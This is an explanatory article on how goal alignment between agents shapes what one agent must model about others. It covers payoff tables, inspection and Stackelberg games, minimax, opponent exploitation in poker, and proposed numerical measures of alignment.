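# How goal alignment changes what an agent must model about other agents

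## What kinds of setting are there, and what can an agent model about others?

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. When several agents share an environment, what each gains from an action depends on what the others do, so each usually needs some model of the others. What that model must contain depends largely on goal alignment, the degree to which the agents want the same outcomes. Game theorists have studied this problem mostly with idealised reasoners, while researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study it with programs that learn by trial and error as other programs around them do the same.

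### A game in one table

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. For example, each month a café pays its baker late or promptly, and the baker delivers ordinary bread or fresh bread, which costs more to make. In each cell, the café's payoff comes first and the baker's second.

| | Ordinary bread | Fresh bread |
|---|---|---|
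| **Café pays late** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Café pays promptly** | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |

A policy is a rule that determines an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. "Always pay late" is a policy, and so is "pay promptly after any month of fresh bread". A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given the other agents' policies. In a single month, the café's best response to either kind of bread is to pay late, which earns it 2 rather than 1, or 4 rather than 3, depending on the bread. The baker's best response is ordinary bread if the café pays late and fresh bread if it pays promptly.

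An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. When this game is played for one month, its only equilibrium is late payment and ordinary bread, which leaves the café with 2 and the baker with 1. Both would prefer prompt payment and fresh bread, but then the café could gain by paying late.

### Five settings

| Setting | How the payoffs relate | Everyday example |
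|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | All agents receive the same payoff from every outcome | Two people carrying a sofa upstairs |
| Opportunistic | The other agent pursues only its own payoff, and helps or harms as that serves it | A taxi driver who takes the short route for a fixed fare and the long one when the meter is running |
| Competitive | Each agent's success comes wholly or partly at the others' expense | Two bakeries bidding for one contract |
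| Adversarial | The other agent's objective is one's own loss | Someone with a grudge who slashes a neighbour's tyres |
| Mixed-motive | Interests partly agree and partly conflict | A buyer and a seller who both want a sale but disagree about the price |

The rows overlap because "opportunistic" and "adversarial" describe an agent's goal, while the other labels describe how the payoffs in a group relate to each other. For example, the café and the baker are both opportunists in a mixed-motive game.

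*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines the group labels exactly, in terms of each agent's reward. In fully cooperative settings, all agents receive identical rewards. At the competitive extreme, the zero-sum game, rewards sum to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive settings, rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed. Theory is simplest in the first two cases. A team with one payoff can look for the best joint policy, and a player in a zero-sum game can use minimax, which means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for learning agents, targets mixed-motive settings, such as supply chains and joint ventures, where neither method describes a best response.

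Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as Black Box*, found that researchers use "cooperative" for anything from sharing information to having the same utility function. Only a shared payoff makes a setting fully cooperative, but it doesn't imply goodwill, since two programs can have the same payoff without either representing the other.

A competitor and an adversary can do equal damage, but for the competitor the other's loss is a by-product. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe agents that draw on a common resource. Taking some of it raises an agent's own reward and does not directly lower anyone else's, yet less remains for the others. For an adversary the loss is the point. Psychologists have a formula that separates the cases, which *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) states as

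U = w_s · p_s + w_o · p_o

where p_s is one's own payoff, p_o is the other person's, and the weights say how much each counts. Weights of (1, 0) describe someone who cares only about their own payoff, and (0, −1) someone who cares only about damaging the other. Equal positive weights describe someone who cares about the total.

With weights (1, 0), the baker is an opportunist who delivers fresh bread if the café pays promptly and ordinary bread if it pays late. With (0, −1), the baker is an adversary who delivers ordinary bread in both cases, even though withholding fresh bread from a prompt payer lowers the baker's own payoff by 1. With equal weights, the baker delivers fresh bread even when the café pays late, because fresh bread then makes the total 4 instead of 3. Paying promptly therefore changes the bread only if the baker is an opportunist. When the café pays late, the opportunist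 and the adversary both deliver ordinary bread.

In a two-player zero-sum game, there is no difference between a self-interested agent and an adversarial one, because maximising one's own payoff also minimises the other's. This may be why the terms are used so loosely. In learning theory, "adversary" often means any opponent, including a merely self-interested one. Conversely, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), which assigns personalities to language models in a simulated fishing community, uses "competitive" for an individual who also tries to minimise what the other person gets.

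"Mixed" has two meanings as well. It can refer to mixed motives within a single pair, as with the buyer and the seller, or to a population that contains both allies and opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the example of football, where team-mates share a reward that is the inverse of the other team's. A footballer can tell from the shirt colours how every other player's interests relate to their own. A buyer cannot classify a seller this way, because their interests agree on one part of the deal and conflict on another.

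### What one agent can model about another

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys several decades of methods. It defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its style of play. Albrecht and Stone observe that many methods that predict actions from past actions work the same way whether goals agree or clash. Methods that infer intentions or beliefs can depend heavily on goal alignment, because the same action can suggest a different intention when goals clash. A team-mate who sprints to the left wing probably wants the ball, while an opponent who does so may be trying to pull a defender out of position.

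The simplest model of another agent records how often it takes each action. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player counts the other's past actions and treats the frequencies as the other's policy. This needs only a record of past actions, and it predicts the next action well if the other agent carries on as before. A single set of counts can't show how behaviour depends on circumstances, so later methods keep separate counts for each situation. But if behaviour depends on the last n observations and each can take m values, there may be mⁿ distributions to learn, or a million for six observations with ten values each.

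A shortcut is to start from a list of known types of agent and update the probability of each as the other agent acts. Albrecht and Stone report that a few observations can be enough when the true type, or one close to it, is on the list. If neither is on the list, the predictions can be wrong without any warning, because the probabilities only compare the listed types with each other.

An agent that knows another's goal can predict its behaviour even in situations that have never come up before. It works out which action would serve that goal and expects that action, assuming the other pursues its goal reasonably well. To learn the goal, it needs to see choices that would differ between the candidate goals. While the café pays late, an opportunist and an adversary would both bake ordinary bread, so even a thousand months of it would not tell the café which kind of baker it has. The café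 could find out by paying promptly for a while. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot that plays a game with a person. The robot keeps a running estimate of the person's strategy and steers play towards "critical decision points", the states in which the person's behaviour reveals most about their goal. Most older methods for recognising plans assume instead that the observed agent does not know anyone is watching. This assumption is fairly harmless with a team-mate, but an adversary who knows it is being watched has good reason to mislead.

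Agents act on their beliefs, which may be false. A baker who hears a rumour that the café is about to close may stop delivering, and this could not be predicted from the baker's habits or goal. To infer another agent's beliefs, an agent needs to know what the other could and could not observe, as well as what it did. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), neural networks trained only on observed behaviour can improve their predictions after a few time steps and infer false beliefs.

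In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested how much a correct belief about an opponent improves a language model's choices. Models played a two-action version of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker earns +1 for matching the opponent's action and −1 otherwise, and the hider earns the reverse. The opponents were algorithms whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. On 54 decisions from recorded games, GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of the opponent's belief and 96.3% of the time when it was given the true belief. The sample is small and the game very simple, but the result suggests that the model had more difficulty inferring the belief than using it. The researchers also warn that good play doesn't prove that a player has modeled its opponent well. With two actions, any forecast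 of the opponent's action on the correct side of 50% leads to the same choice, however inaccurate it is.

A learning rule describes how another agent revises its policy after experience. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls the difficulty this creates the moving-target problem, in which an agent's best policy changes as the others' policies change. An agent that knows the rule can predict some of those changes. Suppose a hider repeats an action after a win and switches after a loss. Against a seeker who wins every round, the hider alternates between two actions. Counting how often it takes each action is useless because each has a frequency of one half, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every move. One language model that Xie and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored 38.3 out of 50 as seeker against an opponent of this kind,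 but 1.0 against an opponent that models how others learn. Modelling a learning rule requires data on what the other agent experienced, including wins and losses, over a period long enough for its policy to change.

Finally, a response function describes how the other agent's policy would change if the agent changed its own. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) gives the example of a government that sets tax rates while citizens adapt, some by moving to another state. The government can't learn how citizens would respond to a different tax policy by watching them under the current one. It has to change the policy and wait for the reaction, which makes the response function the hardest of the five to learn.

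Nguyen-Tang and Arora proved limits on learning against an opponent that adapts to the learner's past policies. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no learner can be sure of eventually doing as well as the best fixed policy, because the opponent can keep punishing the learner for its first policy forever. Even if the opponent has limited memory and reacts in a fixed way, the learner may still have to try a number of policies that grows exponentially with the size of the game. A game with two actions, ten states and five steps has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a quadrillion. Learning becomes feasible if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, because the learner can then use each trial to learn about similar policies.

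### Three kinds of prediction

Suppose the café's owner notices that bread was usually fresh in the months when the café paid promptly. This pattern is good enough for forecasting, so anyone who learns that the café has just paid can expect better bread. But it does not show that paying promptly makes the bread fresher. Summer visitors might give the café the money to pay promptly and also bring the baker enough trade to hire an assistant, in which case paying promptly in January would not improve the bread.

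To predict the effect of its own action, the café needs a causal model, which predicts what happens under an intervention as well as what tends to occur together. Researchers often draw such models as diagrams of arrows. A single action doesn't change the baker's policy. If that policy is to deliver ordinary bread, one prompt payment takes the café from 2 to 1. But the policy may already include reactions, such as "fresh bread in the month after a prompt payment", and the prediction should then include them.

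Changing a whole policy is different, because the baker's policy may change too. Write V(π, g) for the café's payoff when the café follows policy π and the baker follows g, and R(π) for the baker's response to π. For a switch from always paying late (π) to always paying promptly (π′), the two calculations are:

- with the baker's policy held fixed: V(π′, g) − V(π, g) = 1 − 2 = −1
- with the baker's response included: V(π′, R(π′)) − V(π, R(π)) = 3 − 2 = +1

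Equilibrium concerns only the calculation that holds the baker's policy fixed. As Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, no player in equilibrium gains by deviating if all the others carry on as before. The café can therefore be in equilibrium and still have a policy available that would do better once the baker responds to it.

The response function also covers intermediate policies. If the café pays promptly with probability p and the baker knows p, fresh bread earns the baker 3p on average and ordinary bread earns 1 + p. The baker switches to fresh bread once p passes one half. Above that threshold the café earns 4 − p, so it earns almost 3.5 when p is just over one half. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves that a learner can do well against adaptive opponents, assuming their responses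 vary smoothly with its policy. The baker's sudden switch at one half violates this assumption.

Confusing the effect of an action with the effect of a policy can make the best available play look like a mistake. Arora and colleagues construct a case in which a player earns 0 if its last two actions differed. If they matched, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for departing from it. A player who keeps repeating one action could therefore always earn 1/2 more in the current round by departing. But a player who switches every round earns 1 once and 0 after that, and repetition achieves the highest possible long-run average, 1/2. External regret, the usual measure in learning theory, compares a player with the best fixed action while holding the history of play unchanged, so it penalizes the repeating player in every round. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012)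 instead proposed policy regret, which compares the player with what a fixed choice would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it from the start.

The two measures give the same result when the other party does not react. Weather is the standard example, since forecasts do not affect it. Arora names driving among people, trading in markets and defending computer networks as cases where the measures differ.

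## How does the degree of alignment change an agent's best decision?

An agent's best policy can depend on who else is involved, even when the possible losses are the same. Suppose an inspector can check only one of two sites, A or B, each day, and exactly one of them has a fault. The inspector loses 1 if the fault is at the unchecked site and nothing otherwise. The inspector's policy is p, the probability of checking A. Anyone who influences where the fault appears knows p, perhaps from watching the inspector for months, but does not know which site the inspector will check today.

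If the fault is at A with probability q, the inspector's expected loss is

L = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

This formula holds whatever causes the fault. The cause determines whether q depends on p, and in what way.

### Four sources of fault

In the noise case, wear and tear produces a fault at A on 70% of days and at B on the rest, so q is 0.7 for every p and the loss is 0.7 − 0.4p. The loss falls as p rises, so the inspector should always check A, which leaves a loss of 0.3. The inspector needs only a rough record of past faults, because any q above one half leads to the same policy.

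Now suppose a colleague has to do a doubtful repair at one of the sites and wants someone to check it. The colleague picks the site that the inspector is more likely to visit, so the loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It falls to 0 if the inspector always checks A or always checks B. The inspector has to know that the colleague shares the goal and knows p. If the colleague did not know p, the two would need a convention about where to meet.

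A contractor who skimps on materials is an opportunist. Skimping gains the contractor 3 at A or 1 at B if the inspector is at the other site, and 0 if the inspector turns up. If the inspector checks A with probability p, the contractor's expected gain is 3(1 − p) at A and p at B, so the contractor prefers A as long as p is below 0.75. In that range the inspector's loss is 1 − p, and checking A more often reduces it. Once p passes 0.75, the contractor moves to B and the loss jumps from 0.25 to 0.75. The best p is therefore just under 0.75, with a loss of about 0.25. To find it, the inspector has to know how the contractor's two gains compare and that the contractor will react to p.

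An adversary wants the inspector to lose, so it puts the fault wherever a check is less likely. The loss is then the larger of p and 1 − p, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. Setting p = 0.5 is the minimax policy, and the inspector can work it out from its own losses alone.

| Source of the fault | Loss at p = 1 | Loss at p = 0.75 | Loss at p = 0.5 | Best p | What the inspector has to know |
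|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | Which site has more faults |
| Aligned colleague | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | That the colleague shares the goal and knows p |
| Opportunist | 1 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.5 | Just under 0.75 | The ratio of the opportunist's gains, and that the opportunist reacts to p |
| Adversary | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Only the inspector's own losses |

Tossing a coin loses 0.5 in every row, because q drops out of the formula at p = 0.5. Tossing a coin requires no model of anyone, but a good model would reduce the loss by 0.5 with the colleague, about 0.25 with the contractor and 0.2 with wear and tear. Always checking A is the best policy for the first two sources and the worst for the other two, so an inspector who mistakes the contractor for wear and tear loses 1 every day.

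Once the inspector understands the contractor, the contractor does slightly less damage than wear and tear, because the inspector can make A just attractive enough to keep the contractor there, whereas wear and tear doesn't respond to incentives. This works better the more unequal the contractor's gains are. With gains of a at A and b at B, the contractor switches at p = a/(a + b), and the inspector can reduce the loss to about the smaller gain divided by the sum of the two. If the gains are equal, the loss is 0.5, the same as against the adversary, because the contractor then gains exactly when the inspector loses.

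### Commitment and secrecy

This is a leadership game, or Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other plays a best response to it. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to a randomised policy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game without commitment.

The inspector does much better than if the two sides chose simultaneously. In that case, the only equilibrium has the inspector checking A with probability 0.75 and the contractor skimping at each site half the time, and the inspector loses 0.5. The contractor can't always skimp at A, because the inspector would then always check A. A policy of checking A with probability just under 0.75 halves the loss, but only if the contractor believes that the inspector won't switch to always checking A. *Recursive Inspection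 Games* (2014) finds a similar advantage for an inspector who spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period. Once the inspector commits to a randomised policy, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any visits remain. Researchers also use inspection games to model AI oversight, for instance in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026).

The inspector should make the policy public but keep each day's draw secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which studies a defender who can monitor only part of a network, shows that randomising helps only because the attacker responds to the probabilities and not to the current draw. If the contractor could see the inspector's van leave for A, the contractor would skimp at B, and the inspector would lose 1 every day, whatever the value of p. A colleague who saw the van would reduce the loss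 to 0 for every p. Whether the inspector should announce today's destination therefore depends entirely on the other agent's goal. In practice, a defender may not know whether an attacker has seen the policy, so *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proposes a model in which the attacker has observed it with a given probability.

It is also safer for the inspector to stay just under 0.75, because at exactly 0.75 the contractor is indifferent between the sites, and the inspector loses 0.25 or 0.75 depending on how the contractor breaks the tie. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) describes such ties as a recurring feature of games between defenders and attackers. The most common solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, while the weak version assumes the opposite. *Multidefender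 Security Games* (2015) defends the strong version's assumption, at least for a single defender, on the ground that a slight change of policy makes the attacker strictly prefer the option the defender wants. At p = 0.74, for example, the contractor expects 0.78 at A and 0.74 at B, and the inspector loses 0.26.

That argument works if the inspector knows the gains exactly. If skimping at A gains the contractor 2 instead of 3, the contractor switches to B once the probability of checking A passes two thirds, so an inspector who checks A with probability 0.74 loses 0.74. This sensitivity is common. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for a given follower and almost any payoffs for the leader, the leader's best policy either involves no randomness or is unstable. An inspector who is unsure of the gains may prefer to check A with probability 0.7, which loses 0.3 but keeps the contractor at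 A as long as the gain there is more than 7/3 times the gain at B.

### A trap in the data

Suppose the inspector knows nothing about the contractor and begins by tossing a coin to decide where to check. At p = 0.5 the contractor expects 1.5 at A and 0.5 at B, so it puts the fault at A every day. After a hundred days, an inspector who treats this record as a fixed frequency estimates q at 1, concludes that always checking A will reduce the loss to 0, and switches to p = 1. The contractor then moves to B, and the inspector loses every time. If the inspector waits for enough new data and then switches to always checking B, the contractor returns to A.

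More data of the same kind would not have helped, and even some experiments would have misled the inspector. At p = 0.6 the loss is 0.4, and at p = 0.7 it is 0.3. A machine that always broke down at A would produce the same figures, and a straight line through them predicts a loss of 0 at p = 1. The contractor and the machine produce different losses only when p is above 0.75. To tell them apart, the inspector has to test a policy in that range or know what the contractor wants.

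If wear and tear had been the cause, assuming that the recorded frequency would stay the same would have led to the best policy. A method's good track record in a stable environment is therefore poor evidence that it will work among agents who react.

### Can alignment be a single number?

The colleague, the contractor and the adversary seem to lie on a scale from full agreement to full conflict. An agent that could measure its position on that scale might be able to tell how to treat the others. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure alignment in games that fall between constant-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, and common-payoff games. Turner wanted to know what information, beyond an arbitrary payoff table for two players, would yield a number for how aligned they are. Turner suggested that this number should not change when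 someone adds a constant to one player's payoffs or multiplies them by a positive factor, since neither alters what that player prefers. The number might also be different for each player, because one can help the other without being helped in return.

The prisoner's dilemma is a good test case. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so both defect in the only equilibrium, although both would be better off cooperating. The table below gives one version, with the results of two of the proposed measures. Each pair of numbers lists the first player's number first.

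| Outcome | Payoffs | Common part | Opposed part | Kosoy's measure: second player's alignment with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

#### Payoff correlation

An obvious measure of alignment is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes. Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, calls this "game harmony" and relates it to an index that the psychologists Kelley and Thibaut published in 1978. The correlation is 1 for games of pure coordination and −1 for constant-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's average payoff is 2.25 and the average product of the two payoffs is 2.5, so the covariance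 is 2.5 − 2.25² = −2.5625. Each player's payoffs have a variance of 3.6875, so the correlation is −2.5625 / 3.6875, or about −0.69.

The measure predicts fairly well how much people cooperate. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* reports that simple measures of this kind explained two thirds or more of the variance in average cooperation across games including the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game and several trust games. The relationship was weaker in random games, but Zizzo still reports correlations above 0.55 between harmony and cooperation.

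The correlation is much less useful for choosing a policy. In the inspector's game it is 1 for the colleague, −1 for the adversary and −0.82 for the contractor. The inspector can hold the contractor to half the adversary's damage, even though their correlations are close. If the contractor gained 99 at A and 1 at B, the correlation would be −0.59, which still indicates clear conflict, but the inspector could cut the loss to about 0.01. If the contractor gained 1 at A and 3 at B, the correlation would again be −0.82, but the best p would move from just under 0.75 to just over 0.25, so the inspector cannot tell from the correlation which site to favour.

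An agent's best decision can change abruptly even when alignment changes gradually. Zizzo studies games in which each player adds the other's payoff, multiplied by a weight λ, to their own. In one prisoner's dilemma, a player with λ below 1/4 should defect whatever the other does, and a player with λ above 2/3 should cooperate whatever the other does. Between those values, the player should do the opposite of what the other does, so they need to predict the other's action only in this range. If both players have the same λ, the range corresponds to correlations between about −0.33 and 0.64. Zizzo proves more generally that, in any two-player game, the outcome with the highest total payoff becomes an equilibrium if the players put enough weight on each other's payoffs.

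#### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, answered Turner with a measure that depends on what the players do. To find how aligned player B is with player A, hold A's policy fixed and compare A's expected payoff, u, with the best and the worst that B could have given A:

alignment of B with A = (u − worst) / (best − worst)

The result is 1 if B's choice was the best possible for A, and 0 if it was the worst possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, regardless of what the other does, so both score 0 in equilibrium. The measure depends on B's effect on A and not on B's payoffs, so B's alignment with A can differ from A's alignment with B. B can even be perfectly aligned with A in a zero-sum game, if B chooses to play badly.

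Turner accepted this as a solution. In the discussion that followed, one objection was that the measure rates B's action, while the original question was about the incentives a game creates. The contractor example shows the difference. When p is below 0.5, the contractor skimps at site A, the worse site for the inspector, and scores 0. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the contractor still skimps at site A, but it is now the better site for the inspector, so the score is 1. Above 0.75, the contractor skimps at site B instead, and the score drops back to 0. At exactly 0.5, the measure is undefined because nothing the contractor does affects the inspector's expected loss.

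The contractor's goal stays the same throughout, but pursuing it suits the inspector in some cases and not in others. Knowing when it does is useful because the best p lies at the upper end of the range where the score is 1. But to calculate the score for an untried policy, the inspector must already know how the contractor would respond to it, and with that knowledge the inspector can find the best p directly.

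#### A split into two games

Instead of reducing a game to a number, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, divide it into two games. If A and B now stand for the two players' payoffs, then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

The first part is a team game, where both players receive the average of the two payoffs. The second is a zero-sum game over the difference. The table shows both parts for the prisoner's dilemma, where they favor opposite choices. A player who defects against a cooperator lowers the common part from 3 to 2.5 but gains 2.5 in the opposed part, for a net gain of 2.

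The correlation depends on the relative size of the common and opposed parts, not on which actions either part favours. The common part has a variance of 0.5625 and the opposed part a variance of 3.125. When both players' payoffs vary equally, as they do here, the correlation is the common variance minus the opposed variance, divided by their sum, which is again −0.69.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should agree on if they can sign binding contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They earn the most in total if the first vendor goes to the beach alone, for $600, and the second goes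 to the airport, for $80. The team game is worth $340 to each, and the zero-sum game is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second. Adding these values gives $440 and $240, so the first vendor should pay the second $160. The same method gives each player 3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

These sums make sense only if both payoffs are in the same unit. Doubling one player's payoffs changes the split but nobody's preferences, so the method fails Turner's test. Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) adds that their solution applies only to two players, because the minimax value of a zero-sum game does not extend to games with more players.

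*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes another way of splitting games, which gives a very different picture of the prisoner's dilemma. It decomposes any game into a potential game and a harmonic game. In a potential game, a single function captures all the players' incentives to change their actions. In a harmonic game, whenever one player wants to move towards an action, some other player has a reason to move away from the result. Researchers treat the potential part as the aligned one. The prisoner's dilemma is purely a potential game, because one function that rises with each defection describes both players' incentives. By this standard the players are fully aligned, but their shared direction is towards mutual defection. This sense of alignment may be the more relevant one for predicting where learning will lead.

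#### Alignment and capability

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) consider people who each delegate to a machine, which then deals with the other people's machines. They argue that one number cannot describe such a situation, so they use four kinds of measure. Individual alignment compares each machine's preferences with its owner's, and collective alignment compares the machines' preferences with the welfare of the group. Individual capability is how close each machine comes to a best response, and collective capability is how well the machines avoid the losses that come from acting separately.

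Both alignment measures rescale the payoffs and then measure a distance. Because of the rescaling, adding a constant to the payoffs or changing their unit doesn't affect individual alignment. Identical preferences score 1. With the scaling that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, collective alignment is 1 − √((1 − r)/2) for two players whose payoffs vary equally, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here r is the correlation between their payoffs, and r = −0.69 gives a collective alignment of about 0.08. Collective alignment therefore ranks such two-player games in the same order as the correlation does.

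The framework adds a distinction between what is possible and what the players achieve. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Ideally each car would have the motorway to itself, for an average of 6, but the best they can do is take different roads, for an average of 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this gap between the ideal and the attainable shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

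High alignment doesn't guarantee that the players reach the best attainable outcome. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every machine serves its owner perfectly and plays a best response, and collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1. Yet the only equilibrium in these games wastes almost all the available welfare. In their simulations of small random games, raising any of the four measures helped on average, and alignment mattered more than capability. They also found alignment much easier to estimate from data, because it requires only the payoffs at a sample of outcomes. Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on what the agents could have achieved, which they may never have shown.

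#### Equal alignment, different knowledge

Two common-payoff games show why an agent could measure alignment perfectly and still not know what to model. In the first, two volunteers at a food bank each decide whether to pack boxes or wait, and both receive a payoff equal to the number of people packing. In the second, which comes from *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must swerve to their own left or right. They pass safely if both choose the same side and collide otherwise.

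| Food bank | Pack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Pack** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Narrow road | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both games the correlation is 1, the opposed part is zero everywhere and collective alignment is 1. A volunteer should pack regardless of what the other volunteer does, so one who knows nothing about the other loses nothing. A driver's best side depends on which side the other driver chooses, and knowing that the other driver also wants to pass safely does not reveal that choice. A driver who can only guess will crash half the time.

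## Must an agent model an opponent whose goals are opposed to its own?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can protect itself without knowing anything about its opponent. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player has a policy that guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the other does, and that neither can guarantee more. An agent that models its opponent can get more than this minimum if the opponent makes mistakes, but acting on the model usually means accepting a lower guaranteed payoff.

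### The minimax theorem

Matching pennies is the earlier hide-and-seek game played with coins. Two players show heads or tails at the same moment, and the matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability x and the opponent with probability y, the matcher's expected payoff is

V(x, y) = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) − x(1 − y) − (1 − x)y = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

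At x = 1/2 the first factor is 0, so the matcher expects 0 for every y. At any other x, the opponent can make the product negative by favouring the side that the matcher plays less often. The matcher can therefore guarantee at most 0. By the same argument, the opponent can hold the matcher to 0 by setting y = 1/2, but no lower.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. If x and y now stand for whole policies, then

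max over x of min over y of V(x, y) = min over y of max over x of V(x, y) = v

The left side is the matcher's payoff when it commits to a policy first and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. The middle is the matcher's payoff when the opponent commits first. The two are equal, and v is called the value of the game. The theorem depends on randomisation. If the players could only pick heads or tails outright, whoever committed first would lose, so the left side would be −1 and the middle +1.

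An opponent who knows x exactly still can't push the payoff below v. The guarantee holds for every y, including those that a friendly or careless player would choose, so it doesn't require the opponent to be hostile.

### Why any equilibrium policy will do

A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but a player doesn't need to know which one the opponent is playing. All equilibria have the same value, and a policy from one forms an equilibrium with the opposing policy from another (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007, *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*).

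To see why, take two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Since x is a best response to y, V(x, y) ≥ V(x′, y). The opponent wants V to be low and y′ is a best response to x′, so V(x′, y) ≥ V(x′, y′). The first equilibrium is therefore worth at least as much to the matcher as the second. The same argument with the equilibria swapped gives V(x′, y′) ≥ V(x, y′) ≥ V(x, y), so all four values are equal. Neither player can then gain by deviating from (x, y′), so it is also an equilibrium.

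The second step of the proof fails for the two drivers on the narrow road, because the other driver's best response raises the first driver's payoff instead of lowering it. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, but two drivers who follow different equilibria will crash. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, observe that outside zero-sum games, even a program that computes equilibria instantly is of limited help. There may be several equilibria, and the other agents may not be playing any of them.

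### The price of exploiting a mistake

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time. If the matcher shows heads with probability x, its expected payoff is 0.2(2x − 1), which is highest when it always shows heads.

| Matcher's probability of heads | Payoff if the opponent shows heads 60% of the time | Worst possible payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
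| 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −1 |

A policy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the policy's worst possible payoff. Here the matcher takes on 5 units of exploitability for each unit of extra expected payoff. If the opponent keeps the old habit with probability c and otherwise switches to tails, always showing heads has an expected payoff of 0.2c − (1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 5/6.

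The opponent may also be faking the bias. A matcher who tosses a coin earns 0 on average against every y, so the opponent can show too many heads for a hundred rounds without lowering its own average payoff, wait for the matcher to react, and then switch to tails. Even a real bias takes time to detect, since sixty heads in a hundred rounds is only two standard errors away from a fair coin. If the matcher played heads for the next hundred rounds, it would gain 20 on average if the bias was real, and lose 100 if the opponent had switched to tails.

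Johanson and colleagues measured the same problem in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded 5 million hands played by a poker program, counted how often it took each action in each type of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. They did this for seven programs, then played each response against all seven. The table gives some of the winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

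| Policy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Against A80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −701 |
| Best response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1,048 |
| CFR5, a near-equilibrium program | 36 | 93 | 41 |

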